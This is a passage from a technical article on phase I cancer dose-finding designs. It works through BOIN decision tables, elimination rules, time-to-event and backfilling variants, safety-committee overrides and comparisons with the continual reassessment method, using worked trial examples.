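If this closes the lowest dose, the trial ends without an MTD. The probability comes from the Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) posterior, and there is a way to get it without software. It equals the chance that n + 1 patients, each with a DLT probability of exactly φ, would have at most x DLTs between them. For 3 DLTs in 3 patients and a 30% target, this is the chance that four such patients don't all have a DLT:

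1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.992

For 4 in 6, it is the chance that seven patients have at most four DLTs, which is 1 minus the chances of five, six and seven:

1 − (0.0250 + 0.0036 + 0.0002) = 0.971

The same method gives the rest of the row for cohorts of three.

| Patients evaluated at the dose (n) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest x that leaves the dose open | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability that p is above 0.30 | 0.916 | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.938 |
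| Lowest x that closes the dose | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Probability that p is above 0.30 | 0.992 | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.982 |

After 3 DLTs in 6 patients, the trial goes down a level but may return if the lower dose looks safe. After 4 DLTs in 6 patients, it goes down and can't return. The dose also closes after 5 DLTs in 9 patients, but only narrowly, since a cutoff of 0.96 would leave it open.

Without the three-patient minimum, one or two early DLTs could close a dose. With a 30% target, two DLTs in the first two patients give a 0.973 probability that the DLT rate exceeds the target, which is enough to close the dose. With a 20% target, a DLT in the first patient gives a probability of 0.96. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues explain the minimum as protection against closing a safe dose by mistake.

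Even so, the rule gives little protection in the first cohort. A dose with a true DLT rate of 50% produces three DLTs in three patients only one time in eight. It produces at least two half the time, so the ordinary "de-escalate" entry moves the trial off such a dose more often than the rule does. The rule can also close the dose that the investigators are looking for, since a dose with a true rate of 30% produces three DLTs in three patients 2.7% of the time.

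Gao and colleagues point out that the elimination rule uses the uniform prior, while BOIN's boundaries use the prior with only three values. Anyone recomputing the table has to use the right prior for each row.

Investigators who are uneasy about continuing at a toxic lowest dose can choose a stricter option in Yan and colleagues' software. The option lowers the cutoff for that dose from 0.95 to 0.90. With cohorts of three and up to twelve patients, this changes only two counts, so the trial now also ends after 2 DLTs in 3 patients or 6 in 12. But if the lowest dose is in fact the MTD, with a true DLT rate of exactly 30%, the chance that the trial ends after its first three patients rises from 2.7% to 21.6%.

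A second option ends the trial once a set number of patients have received the current dose, on the theory that a trial that settles on one dose has probably found the MTD. Yan and colleagues recommend a number from 9 to 18. They warn that the option makes a trial less likely to stop for safety when the lowest dose is too toxic, and the table above shows how this can happen. Suppose the limit is 12, and the lowest dose has 2 DLTs in 3 patients, then 3 in 6, 4 in 9 and 6 in 12. None of these counts closes the dose. The trial stops at 12 patients without trying another dose, and the lowest dose becomes the MTD under the paper's selection rule, although half the patients had a DLT. With the stricter cutoff, the trial would have ended after three patients.

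### A 30-patient trial, decision by decision

Yuan and colleagues constructed a hypothetical trial to show the table in use. It has five doses, a 30% target and 30 patients, and it begins with accelerated titration. Three of the patients cannot be evaluated. The counts below include all evaluable patients treated at the dose so far.

| Patients | Dose level | DLTs in evaluable patients | Observed rate | Decision |
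|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 in 1 | 0 | Escalate |
| 2 | 2 | 0 in 1 | 0 | Escalate |
| 3 to 5 | 3 | 1 in 3 | 0.333 | Stay |
| 6 to 8 (8 not evaluable) | 3 | 1 in 5 | 0.200 | Escalate |
| 9 to 11 | 4 | 2 in 3 | 0.667 | De-escalate |
| 12 to 14 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.125 | Escalate |
| 15 to 17 | 4 | 2 in 6 | 0.333 | Stay |
| 18 to 20 (19 not evaluable) | 4 | 2 in 8 | 0.250 | Stay |
| 21 to 23 (23 not evaluable) | 4 | 3 in 10 | 0.300 | Stay |
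| 24 to 26 | 4 | 4 in 13 | 0.308 | Stay |
| 27 to 29 | 4 | 4 or 5 in 16 | 0.250 or 0.313 | Stay |
| 30 | 4 | 5 in 17 | 0.294 | End of trial |

From patient 18 onwards, the running DLT counts can be worked out from the doses given. Yuan and colleagues report that patients 18 to 30 all received dose level 4, which ended with 5 DLTs in 17 evaluable patients. The only count that keeps the trial at the same dose is 2 DLTs with eight evaluable patients, 3 with ten, and 4 with thirteen. With sixteen, either 4 or 5 would keep it there.

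Patient 3, treated at dose level 3, has the first DLT. The table entry for 1 DLT in 1 patient is "de-escalate", but the titration rule enlarges the cohort to three after a first DLT, so the investigators treat patients 4 and 5 at the same dose before consulting the table again. Neither has a DLT, so the count is 1 in 3 and the entry is "stay". If the protocol left out the titration rule, treating patients 4 and 5 at dose level 3 would depart from the table.

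Patient 8 is not evaluable, which leaves 1 DLT in 5 patients at dose level 3, and the dose goes up. Two of the next three patients have a DLT at dose level 4. Yuan and colleagues say that a 3+3 trial would stop here and name dose level 3 as the MTD, with an estimated DLT rate of 20% (1 in 5) and a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. That assumes the investigators count patient 8 as treated, because the paper's version of 3+3 calls for three more patients at the lower dose unless six have already had it, and only five of the six patients at dose level 3 were evaluable.

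The BOIN trial goes down to dose level 3, where three more patients have no DLT, and then returns to dose level 4 and stays there. It ends with 5 DLTs in 17 evaluable patients, an estimated rate of 29.4% with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 56%. Dose level 4 is the MTD. The interval is still wide, but much narrower than the one from five patients.

The example illustrates the procedure, but it can't establish that BOIN found the right dose, because Yuan and colleagues chose the outcomes and there are no true DLT rates to check the result against. The result depends heavily on patients 15 to 17, none of whom had a DLT. If one of them had, the count at dose level 4 would have been 3 in 6 and the trial would have gone back down a level. If two had, the count would have been 4 in 6 and the elimination rule would have closed the dose permanently.

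With the early-stopping option, the trial would have needed a few fewer patients. It would have ended after patient 26 if the limit were 12 evaluable patients at a dose, or after patient 23 if the limit were 12 treated patients. Dose level 4 would have been the MTD either way, but the protocol has to specify which patients count towards the limit.

### Choosing the MTD at the end

The decision table only gives a dose for the next cohort. To choose the MTD, the statistician uses the results from every dose. True toxicity rates should rise with dose, but the observed rates don't always do so, so the statistician adjusts them with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of rates that never falls as the dose rises. Whenever a dose has a lower rate than the dose below it, the statistician pools the patients from the two doses and gives both doses the pooled rate. The statistician repeats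 this until no rate falls, then picks the dose whose adjusted rate is closest to the target.

An example trial enrolls 21 patients in cohorts of three, with a target DLT rate of 30%. The first cohort has no DLTs, so the trial moves to dose level 2. The cumulative count there is 1 DLT in 3 patients, then 2 in 6, then 2 in 9, and the trial escalates. At dose level 3 the count is 1 in 3, then 1 in 6, and the trial escalates again. The last three patients receive dose level 4, and two of them have a DLT.

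| Dose level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLTs in patients | 0 in 3 | 2 in 9 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |
| Observed rate | 0 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Rate after pooling | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.667 |

Dose level 3 has a lower observed rate than dose level 2. Pooling the two gives 3 DLTs in 15 patients, or 20%. This is closer to the 30% target than 0% or 67% is, so dose levels 2 and 3 tie for the MTD. Because the true rates should rise with dose, BOIN breaks a tie below the target in favour of the highest dose, and a tie above it in favour of the lowest. The MTD is therefore dose level 3.

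Dose level 4, the last dose given, was the right one to try after 1 DLT in 6 patients, but the two DLTs that followed were evidence against it. Choosing the dose with the observed rate closest to 30% would select dose level 2, at 22%, over dose level 3, at 17%. That would treat a difference of one or two patients as evidence that the higher dose is safer, which contradicts the trial's assumption that higher doses are at least as toxic as lower ones.

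In Yuan and colleagues' 30-patient trial, the observed rates are 0, 0, 0.125 and 0.294. They never fall as the dose rises, so no pooling is necessary, and the MTD is also the last dose given. Nobody received dose level 5, so it has no estimate, and its true rate could be closer to 30%. A 3+3 trial uses even less of the data, since it selects the dose one level below the first dose with too many DLTs and ignores the results at other doses.

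Two details can confuse someone repeating the calculation. Gao and colleagues note that the original BOIN paper has no rule for a tie exactly at the target, so the protocol should supply one. Yan and colleagues' software prints estimates that differ slightly from the raw rates, such as 0.02 instead of 0 for a dose with no DLTs in three patients.

### Tables in real trials

Yuan and colleagues found that 32 of the 34 phase I trials published in *Clinical Cancer Research* in 2015 used 3+3 or a close variant. BOIN was then used mainly at two cancer centres in Houston, where several of its developers worked. Interval designs have since spread to company trials, including the elranatamab trial, which used mTPI with a 25% target and an interval from 20% to 30%. These settings are enough to work out the first decisions in a standard mTPI table and compare them with BOIN's at the same target.

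| DLTs in patients treated | mTPI, 0.20 to 0.30 | BOIN, default boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 3 | Escalate | Escalate |
| 1 in 3 | Stay | De-escalate |
| 2 in 3 | De-escalate | De-escalate |
| 3 in 3 | De-escalate and close the dose | De-escalate and close the dose |
| 0 in 6 | Escalate | Escalate |
| 1 in 6 | Stay | Escalate |
| 2 in 6 | Stay | De-escalate |
| 3 in 6 | De-escalate | De-escalate |
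| 4 to 6 in 6 | De-escalate and close the dose | De-escalate and close the dose |

BOIN and mTPI lead to different decisions at three DLT counts, all common in a trial with cohorts of three. At a dose with a true DLT rate of 25%, the chance of exactly one DLT in the first three patients is 42%. After that result, an mTPI trial would treat three more patients at the same dose, while a BOIN trial would lower the dose. After 1 DLT in 6 patients, BOIN would choose a higher dose than mTPI. A trial report therefore needs to give the target, the interval and the design's name so that readers can judge whether the investigators followed their own rules.

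### What regulators have said

Ying Yuan and J. Jack Lee of the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston submitted BOIN to the FDA in March 2020. The agency reviewed it under its Fit-for-Purpose Initiative, which assesses drug development methods and publishes the results so that others can use them. The FDA's *Drug Development Tools Fit-for-Purpose Initiative* page lists the agency's response as issued on December 10, 2021. It also lists MCP-Mod, another statistical method for dose finding, which the agency accepted in 2016.

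In its letter, the FDA limits the determination to phase I trials that look for an MTD and use the local BOIN design with equal priors, including the corrections Yuan's group made during the review. The determination doesn't cover the global design or unequal priors, although the agency doesn't rule these out and says that further research on unequal priors may be useful. Li and Pan's tables with historical information therefore fall outside it. Changing φ1 or φ2 seems to be allowed, since Gao and colleagues describe the default values as recommendations that investigators can adjust for a particular trial.

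The FDA also warns that BOIN may estimate toxicity poorly if its assumptions fail, for example when side effects appear late. It asked Yuan's group to publish an erratum and make sure their software matched the corrected design. Sponsors still have to show that the design suits their own trial, because the FDA's letter asks for careful consideration of "the scientific validity of the candidate designs in the context of the intended application".

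Europe's position is less clear. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has its own route for assessing new methods, described in *Qualification of novel methodologies (QoNM) for medicinal product development* (2026). Quanticate, which sells statistical services for clinical trials, claims in an advertisement for a podcast episode that both the FDA and the EMA endorse BOIN as "fit for purpose". That phrase is the name of the FDA's programme, so a sponsor should ask to see an EMA opinion before relying on the claim. Belgium's medicines regulator, the FAMHP, lists mTPI and BOIN as examples of model-assisted designs in its slides *Specific aspects regarding clinical assessment of early phase trials for oncological drugs*, but this is not an endorsement.

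### What an auditor can check

An auditor needs surprisingly little to check a trial's dose decisions. Suppose they have the decision table and a list of patients in order of enrolment, with each patient's dose, whether the patient was evaluable and whether the patient had a DLT. They can then do the following:

- Count x and n at each decision, look up the entry and compare it with the dose that the next cohort received.
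- Confirm that nobody received a dose after the elimination rule had closed it.
- Repeat the isotonic regression and check the choice of MTD.

None of this requires access to the investigators' software. If the protocol gives the settings, the auditor can also recompute the table, preferably with a program that the trial's statisticians didn't write. Lu's *BOINTable* documents a function that does this, in an R package separate from Yan and colleagues'. The function takes the target, φ1, φ2, the two parameters of the Beta prior and the elimination cutoff, and returns a decision for every pair of x and n.

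An auditor who has only the list and the table can still raise a false alarm. In Yuan and colleagues' hypothetical trial, an auditor who didn't know the titration rule would count patient 4's dose as a breach. The maximum sample size and the early stopping rule also have to come from the protocol.

The larger gap is in the data. An auditor who trusts the list can confirm that the decisions follow from x and n, but x and n depend on clinical judgements about which side effects were DLTs and which patients were evaluable. A single judgement can change the dose. For each of the three patients whom Yuan and colleagues left out of the counts, the table below shows what the next decision would have been if that patient had been evaluable and the rest of the trial up to that point were unchanged.

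| Patient | Left out, as in the example | Counted, without a DLT | Counted, with a DLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 5: escalate | 1 in 6: escalate | 2 in 6: stay |
| 19 | 2 in 8: stay | 2 in 9: escalate | 3 in 9: stay |
| 23 | 3 in 10: stay | 3 in 11: stay | 4 in 11: de-escalate |

All three exclusions could have changed the next dose. If patient 19 had completed the observation window without a DLT, patients 21 to 23 would have received dose level 5, which the example trial never tried. If patient 23 had experienced a DLT, the trial would have gone back to dose level 3. An investigator who wanted to avoid a particular decision could sometimes do so by declaring one patient unevaluable, and the resulting list would still match the table. To detect this, an auditor needs the patients' medical records and the date of each exclusion, to check whether the investigator already knew what the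 next dose would be.

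## When outcomes are late or the table is not followed

When investigators declare a patient unevaluable, they remove that patient from the count permanently. A patient still under observation will have an outcome, but it may come after the next cohort is ready for treatment. Lin and Yuan (2018), in *Time-to-Event Model-Assisted Designs to Accelerate Phase I Clinical Trials*, point out that mTPI and the keyboard design, like BOIN, have to wait for those outcomes. With a 28-day observation window and two new patients a week, about five people arrive while the investigators wait for the outcomes of a cohort of three.

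Trials of newer cancer drugs have to wait longer for outcomes. *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 36 trials of targeted drugs in which 57% of grade 3 and 4 toxicities appeared after the first treatment cycle. A one-cycle observation window misses those toxicities, but a three-month window can make an ordinary trial take several years.

### Six patients, three still under observation

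Suppose six patients have received a dose in a trial with a target DLT rate of 30%. One has had a DLT, two have finished the window without one, and three are halfway through it with no DLT so far. If the investigators count the three pending patients as safe, the result is 1 DLT in 6 patients and the BOIN entry is "escalate". If they leave the pending patients out, the result is 1 in 3 and the entry is "stay".

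The table below shows the possible final DLT counts and their probabilities, assuming that the dose's true DLT rate is 30% and that DLTs are spread evenly over the window. Under these assumptions, each pending patient has an 18% chance of a DLT in the second half.

| Further DLTs among the three | Probability | Final count | BOIN entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 1 in 6 | Escalate |
| 1 | 36% | 2 in 6 | Stay |
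| 2 | 8% | 3 in 6 | De-escalate |
| 3 | 0.5% | 4 in 6 | De-escalate and close the dose |

Investigators who count the pending patients as safe therefore have a 44% chance of raising the dose when the complete data would not support it. Leaving the pending patients out makes the dose look more toxic than it is, because a DLT counts on the day it happens but a patient without one counts only when the window closes. If 100 patients started this dose on the same day, then by halfway through the window 15 would have had a DLT and none would have completed the window. The estimated DLT rate at that point would be 100% if the pending patients were left out and 15% if they were all counted as safe.

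### Counting part of a patient

Time-to-event designs, whose names begin with "TITE", give a pending patient partial credit. Let p be the probability that a patient will have a DLT, and w the probability that a DLT would have appeared by now in such a patient. The probability that a patient has had no DLT so far is the probability of never having one, 1 − p, plus the probability of having one later, p(1 − w), which adds up to 1 − wp.

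Lin and Yuan replace 1 − wp with (1 − p)ʷ, which is the contribution of w patients who finished without a DLT. For p = 0.30 and w = 0.5, the two expressions give 0.850 and 0.837, and the error stays below 0.0255 for any p up to 0.40. The approximation makes the decision depend only on the sum of the w values, whereas the exact expression uses each patient's w separately, which creates too many combinations to list in advance. In simulated trials, the two versions assigned different doses about 1.3% of the time.

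If DLTs are spread evenly over the window, w is the fraction of the window that the patient has completed. In the example, the effective number of patients without a DLT is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Investigators look up the decision in the table using this number and the numbers of DLTs and pending patients. These are the main rows for six treated patients in Lin and Yuan's TITE-keyboard table for a 30% target.

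| DLTs so far | Patients pending | Escalate if the effective number without a DLT is | Stay if it is | De-escalate if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | any value | | |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | at least 3.07 | below 3.07 | |
| 1 | 4 or 5 | at least 3.07 | between 1.88 and 3.07 | at most 1.88 |
| 2 | 0 | | any value | |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | | above 3.75 | at most 3.75 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | | | any value |

A separate rule forbids escalation until at least two patients have finished the window. With 3.5 effective patients, the entry is "escalate". If the pending patients had each completed only a third of the window, the number would be 3.0 and the entry would be "stay". To check such a decision, an auditor needs each patient's follow-up time on the day the investigators made it.

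Partial credit can also lead to an earlier dose reduction. In Lin and Yuan's hypothetical melanoma trial, one of three patients at the second dose has a DLT, while the other two have completed a third and a sixth of the window, respectively. If those two counted as safe, the DLT rate would be 1 in 3 and the next cohort would stay at the same dose. With partial credit, they count as half a patient together, so the rate is 1 in 1.5 and the next cohort receives the lower dose.

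*Time-to-event Bayesian Optimal Interval Design to Accelerate Phase I Trials* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents TITE-BOIN, which instead estimates how many DLTs the pending patients will still have. According to the formula in Chen and colleagues' paper, this estimate is p/(1 − p) times the amount of follow-up still to come, measured in windows, where p is calculated from the finished patients and a weak prior. In the example, p is 0.2875 and 1.5 windows remain, so the formula adds 0.61 of a DLT. The estimated rate is 1.61/6, or 27%, and the dose stays the same. Lin and Yuan also sketch a version of BOIN that uses effective patients, which estimates the rate at 1/4.5, or 22%, and raises the dose. Both approximations are reasonable, but they lead to different decisions here, so the protocol has to name the method as well as the boundaries.

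*Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* reports a kidney cancer trial that used TITE-BOIN with a 30% target and a nine-week window.

### If toxicity comes late in the window

The even-spread assumption gives pending patients too much credit if most DLTs come late. Lin and Yuan tested an alternative that puts one sixth of DLTs in the first third of the window, one third in the middle and half in the last. A patient halfway through then counts as a third of a patient. The effective number in the example falls from 3.5 to 3.0, and the entry changes from "escalate" to "stay".

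Over whole trials, the difference was small. The alternative was slightly more cautious, which helped when the MTD was a low dose and hurt when it was a high one. Chen and colleagues varied the share of DLTs in the second half of the window from 30% to 70% and found fewer overdosed patients as the share rose. They attribute this to the design's greater caution when fewer outcomes are known, even though late DLTs make pending patients look safer than they are.

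### How much time it saves, and at what cost

Lin and Yuan simulated trials of 36 patients with a 30% target, a three-month window and two new patients a month. The results below are for six doses with true DLT rates of 8%, 15%, 29%, 43%, 50% and 57%. The CRM trials waited for every outcome. Rolling six is a variant of 3+3 that can enrol up to six patients at a dose while outcomes are pending.

| Design | Average duration (months) | Correct selection rate | Trials with over half the patients above the MTD |
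|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 49.8 | 62.8% | 19.4% |
| TITE-CRM | 26.6 | 61.7% | 18.2% |
| TITE-keyboard | 27.2 | 55.5% | 7.5% |
| TITE-mTPI | 26.9 | 56.4% | 12.7% |
| Rolling six | 38.0 | 25.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows use the same model, so comparing them isolates the effect of not waiting. Without waiting, the trial takes a little over half the time and loses about one percentage point of accuracy. TITE-keyboard is less accurate here but overdoses far fewer patients. Lin and Yuan did not include an ordinary keyboard trial, so we can't tell from the table how much of either difference comes from the pending data. Kojima (2022) did include one in a similar set-up, in *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial*. The average time savings he reports for a further version that stops early imply that TITE-keyboard and TITE-BOIN each save about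 19 months over the ordinary designs.

Other simulations also show a small drop in accuracy. In *PKComb-BOIN12* (2026), which covers designs for drug combinations, the time-to-event version of one design chose the correct dose 2.9 percentage points less often than the standard version, while that of the other design chose it no less often.

The time saved depends on when investigators suspend enrolment to wait for data. *PoD-TPI* (2019) presents a design that shortened trials by an average of 70 days compared with mTPI-2. The paper notes that no design can rule out decisions that the complete data would have changed, but that rules for suspending enrolment can make them rarer. *Statistical Frameworks for Oncology Dose-Finding Designs with Late-Onset Toxicities* (2020) describes the strictest setting, in which a PoD-TPI trial waits whenever the pending outcomes could show the planned decision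 to be too aggressive. With 1 DLT in 6 patients and three outcomes pending, both "escalate" and "stay" could prove too aggressive, so the trial would wait.

TITE-BOIN originally suspended enrolment when more than half the outcomes at the current dose were pending. In practice, Chen, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Practical Considerations for Using the TITE-BOIN Design*, found protocols that ranged from no waiting rule to a requirement that two thirds of outcomes be known. They recommend two rules:

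- Wait if fewer than 51% of the patients at the dose have a known outcome.
- Wait if the entry is "escalate" and any pending patient has completed less than 25% of the window.

The 51% figure is meant for cases like the example, where exactly three of six outcomes are known. The trial could continue under the original rule, but must wait for a fourth outcome under the new one. Chen, Chen and Zhang report that a trial with both rules in place is about as accurate and safe as one that waits for every outcome.

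### Adding patients at doses already passed

While escalation is paused to wait for outcomes, investigators can give new patients a lower dose that has already looked safe, which is called backfilling. Backfilling has become more common since the FDA began asking cancer drug developers to compare several doses instead of taking the MTD forward, because the comparison needs more patients at the lower doses.

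*Backfilling Patients in Phase I Dose-Escalation Trials Using Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Zhao, Yuan and Korn, 2024) adds backfilling to BOIN in a design called BF-BOIN. Chen and colleagues' version, BE-BOIN, adds TITE-BOIN's method for handling pending outcomes. In both, a dose is open for backfilling if it is below the current dose, its DLT rate is acceptable, at least one patient at that dose or a lower one has responded to treatment, and the number of patients at that dose is under a cap, which Chen and colleagues set at 12.

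Results from the extra patients can contradict the escalation decision. In Chen and colleagues' example, none of three patients at the current dose has had a DLT, so the table entry is "escalate". At a lower dose, 2 of 5 patients have had a DLT after backfilling, so the entry is "de-escalate". The two results can't both be accurate if toxicity rises with dose.

Both designs settle the conflict by pooling all patients from the lower dose up to the current one and comparing the pooled rate with the usual boundaries. If the two doses are adjacent, the pooled count is 2 in 8, or 25%, so at a 30% target the trial stays at the current dose. If the lower dose had produced 4 DLTs in 8 patients, the pooled count would be 4 in 11, or 36.4%, just above the de-escalation boundary of 35.8%. The trial must then go down to the highest dose at which the pooled rate is acceptable. The lower dose has a rate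 of 50%, so the trial would drop two levels, to the dose below that one, even though nobody at the current dose had a DLT.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, BE-BOIN chose the correct MTD 55.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for BF-BOIN, which waits for each escalation cohort's outcomes. BF-BOIN trials lasted an average of 64.5 months, including a later stage comparing two doses, and BE-BOIN trials were 15 months shorter. Backfilling improved accuracy only slightly, because most of the extra patients received doses below the MTD. BE-BOIN treated almost ten more patients than TITE-BOIN and chose the correct MTD 2.7 percentage points more often.

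### When a committee overrides the table

The statistician can write and simulate rules in advance for handling pending outcomes and backfilled patients. It is harder to account for a safety committee that departs from the table during the trial. In model-based trials, departures from the recommended dose are expected. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* describes a committee that formally decides whether to follow the model's recommendation or choose another dose, using information other than DLTs.

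Severe difficulty in swallowing is so common during combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy for lung cancer that protocols usually don't count it as a DLT. But if every patient at one dose develops it, that dose may be above the MTD, according to *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TiTE-CRM)*. With no DLTs counted, a decision table would still recommend escalation.

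There appears to be no published count of how often committees override their tables, so the evidence comes from individual trials. *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* re-examines a trial of quercetin, a plant compound, in 52 cancer patients. The investigators were supposed to follow 3+3 but departed from it in both directions:

- **Towards speed:** They raised the dose from 945 to 1,400 mg/m² after a cohort with a DLT, and stayed at 1,400 after DLTs in two successive cohorts. Later they went from 630 to 945 after another DLT.
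- **Towards caution:** They lowered the dose from 1,400 to 945 after a cohort with no DLTs, perhaps as a delayed response to the earlier ones.

The two kinds of override affect the statistician's computed properties differently. Suppose a committee using the 30% table always escalates after 1 DLT in 3 patients, where the entry is "stay". At a dose with a true DLT rate of 50%, the chance of escalating after the first cohort rises from 12.5% to 50%, and the simulated overdosing figures no longer apply. The override also breaks long-memory coherence, because the observed rate of one in three is above the target.

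If the committee treats a second cohort at every dose before escalating, even when the first has no DLTs, the next patients are safer than under the table, but the trial uses more of its patients at low doses. With five doses and 30 patients, it would reach the top dose with six patients left instead of 18. If the top dose is the MTD, the trial is more likely to miss it, and the simulated correct selection rate is too high.

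A protocol can allow for this difference by treating the table entry as a ceiling, so that the committee may choose a lower dose but never a higher one. The statistician can simulate trials in which the committee often chooses a lower dose and report how much accuracy is lost. Overrides to a higher dose have no comparable limit, so a committee that wants them should amend the table and simulate it again before treating more patients.

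### Changing the definitions during the trial

A protocol amendment can change x and n without any new patients. Chen and colleagues recommend lengthening the observation window if DLTs unexpectedly appear after it ends. Their table measures follow-up in multiples of the window length, so it still works after the change, but patients who had completed the original window become pending again.

For example, suppose a dose has 1 DLT in 6 patients and the other five have completed a 21-day window. The table entry is "escalate". If an amendment extends the window to 42 days, those five patients are only halfway through and count as 2.5 patients without a DLT. The entry in Lin and Yuan's table becomes "stay", and enrolment would stop under the 51% rule. Chen and colleagues warn that the amended design's performance is hard to simulate, because the statistician has to specify what would trigger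 the change and guess how many DLTs fall outside the original window.

Changing the dose of patients already on treatment causes a different problem, because their results then belong fully to neither dose. *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* describes a liver cancer trial in which none of 12 patients had a DLT, so the investigators declared the highest dose, 0.75 mg/kg, the MTD and began treating a larger group. After two of those patients developed dangerously low platelet counts, the investigators lowered the MTD to 0.60 mg/kg. Sixteen patients who had already started treatment received a lower dose in later cycles, and the investigators left them out of the formal safety analysis. Only four more patients then started on the new MTD.

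Reviewers may also reclassify an event after the trial has moved to another dose. Suppose the trial escalated after 1 DLT in 6 patients, and none of the first three patients at the new dose has had a DLT. A review then finds two more DLTs among the original six, making the count 3 in 6. Ordinary BOIN uses only the count at the current dose, so the entry is still "escalate". The correction would affect the final choice of MTD but would not protect the next cohort.

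The conflict rule from BF-BOIN could fill this gap if the protocol extended it to corrected counts. The pooled result would then be 3 DLTs in 9 patients, or 33%, and the trial would stay at the current dose. If only one event were reclassified, the pooled result would be 2 in 9, or 22%, and the trial would still escalate.

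## Fixed tables compared with full models

Correcting the DLT count at a lower dose doesn't change a decision table's recommendation at the current dose, but it can change the recommendation from a full model such as the CRM. The CRM fits one curve to the results from every dose, so DLTs at a low dose also raise the estimated toxicity of higher doses.

### One count, two histories

One version of the CRM uses this curve:

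DLT rate at a dose = (advance guess for that dose)^exp(α)

The statistician's advance guesses of the toxicity rates are called the skeleton, and α is a single unknown number that moves the whole curve up or down. After each cohort, the statistician uses Bayes' theorem to update the estimate of α with data from every patient in the trial so far. The next cohort receives the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target.

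A model with only three possible curves works the same way and needs no software. Suppose a trial has four doses and a 30% target, and the statistician considers these curves equally likely beforehand.

| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mild | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Two trials have followed BOIN's table up to dose 3, and in each, two of the first three patients at that dose had a DLT. In the first trial, none of the six patients at the lower doses had a DLT. In the second, one of six patients had a DLT at each lower dose.

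Under the middle curve, the first trial's results have a probability proportional to 0.9³ × 0.8³ × 0.3² × 0.7, or 0.0235. The corresponding values are 0.0220 for the toxic curve and 0.0200 for the mild curve. Dividing each value by the sum of all three gives that curve's posterior probability. Averaging the curves, weighted by these probabilities, gives the estimated rate at each dose.

| | First trial | Second trial |
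|---|---|---|
| Dose 1 | 0 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| Dose 2 | 0 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| Dose 3 | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Probability of the toxic, middle and mild curves | 0.335, 0.359, 0.306 | 0.566, 0.334, 0.100 |
| Estimated rate at dose 2 | 0.203 | 0.247 |
| Estimated rate at dose 3 | 0.337 | 0.403 |
| Decision from BOIN's table | De-escalate | De-escalate |
| Decision from the three curves | Stay | De-escalate |

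In the first trial, the clean results at doses 1 and 2 make the toxic curve less plausible, and dose 3 remains the closest to 30%. In the second trial, dose 2 is closer. Earlier results don't change every decision. After 1 DLT in 3 patients at dose 3, the three-curve model would keep both trials at that dose.

The model's recommendation depends on which curves the statistician includes. Suppose a fourth curve, with the same prior probability as the others, has rates of 2%, 5% and 70% at the first three doses. In the first trial, its posterior probability is 64%, the estimated rate at dose 3 rises to 57%, and the model lowers the dose. The six patients without a DLT at the lower doses support staying at dose 3 only if the statistician has ruled out a sudden jump in toxicity.

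The same disagreement occurs with standard settings. *Statistical Frameworks for Oncology Dose-Finding Designs with Late-Onset Toxicities* gives a case with a 20% target, no DLTs among three patients at dose 1 and one DLT among three patients at dose 2. The CRM with its default prior stays at dose 2, and mTPI-2 goes down to dose 1.

### What the CRM does for each count

Ji and Yang tried to produce a decision table for the CRM by simulating 10,000 trials in each of 14 scenarios, with six doses, a 30% target and 51 patients in cohorts of three. Whenever a dose had x DLTs in n patients, they recorded whether the CRM raised, kept or lowered the dose for the next cohort. After 1 DLT in 3 patients, it kept the dose more than half the time. After 2 in 3, it lowered the dose about half the time and kept it the other half.

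Ji and Yang call the CRM's rules "random" and those of the interval designs fixed. Under the CRM, if two of three patients have had a serious side effect, a safety committee can't tell from that count alone whether the next three will receive the same dose. The committee could reasonably see this as inconsistency. Ji and Yang argue that a sound statistical principle, such as using all the data, need not lead to ethically sound decisions in a small trial. They note that clinicians found some of the original CRM's decisions unacceptable, which led other statisticians to add safety rules.

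But the CRM's decisions vary because the simulated trials had different results at other doses, as in the two trials above, not because it chooses at random. On this reading, the split occurs because the model uses information that a table leaves out.

The published frequencies combine all histories, so they can't show which reading is right. To defend the "stay" decisions, one would need to know whether they followed clean results at lower doses and whether the true DLT rate was lower in those trials. Some may come from trials already at the lowest dose, which can't de-escalate and so would count as staying under Ji and Yang's method of recording. The frequencies also depend on the 14 scenarios, so they describe the CRM's behaviour across those trials but don't predict what it will do in a particular one.

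A committee that insists on lowering the dose after 2 DLTs in 3 patients can add that rule to the CRM. The rule then overrides the model's recommendation in the cases where the lower doses looked safest.

### Committing to a model in advance

Investigators can commit in advance to a full model as well as to a table. The late-onset review points out that in any design that waits for complete outcomes, the next dose is a deterministic function of the earlier doses and outcomes. If the protocol fixes the skeleton, the prior, the safety rules and the code, two statisticians with the same data will get the same dose. Software that approximates the posterior by random sampling also needs a fixed seed, since two runs could otherwise give different doses when two are almost equally close to the target.

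Investigators can also write out a model's decisions before the trial. In *Dose transition pathways* (2015), Yap, Billingham and colleagues proposed listing the dose the model would recommend after each possible sequence of results. They wanted to answer the complaint that model-based designs are a "black box" and to avoid delays at each dose decision.

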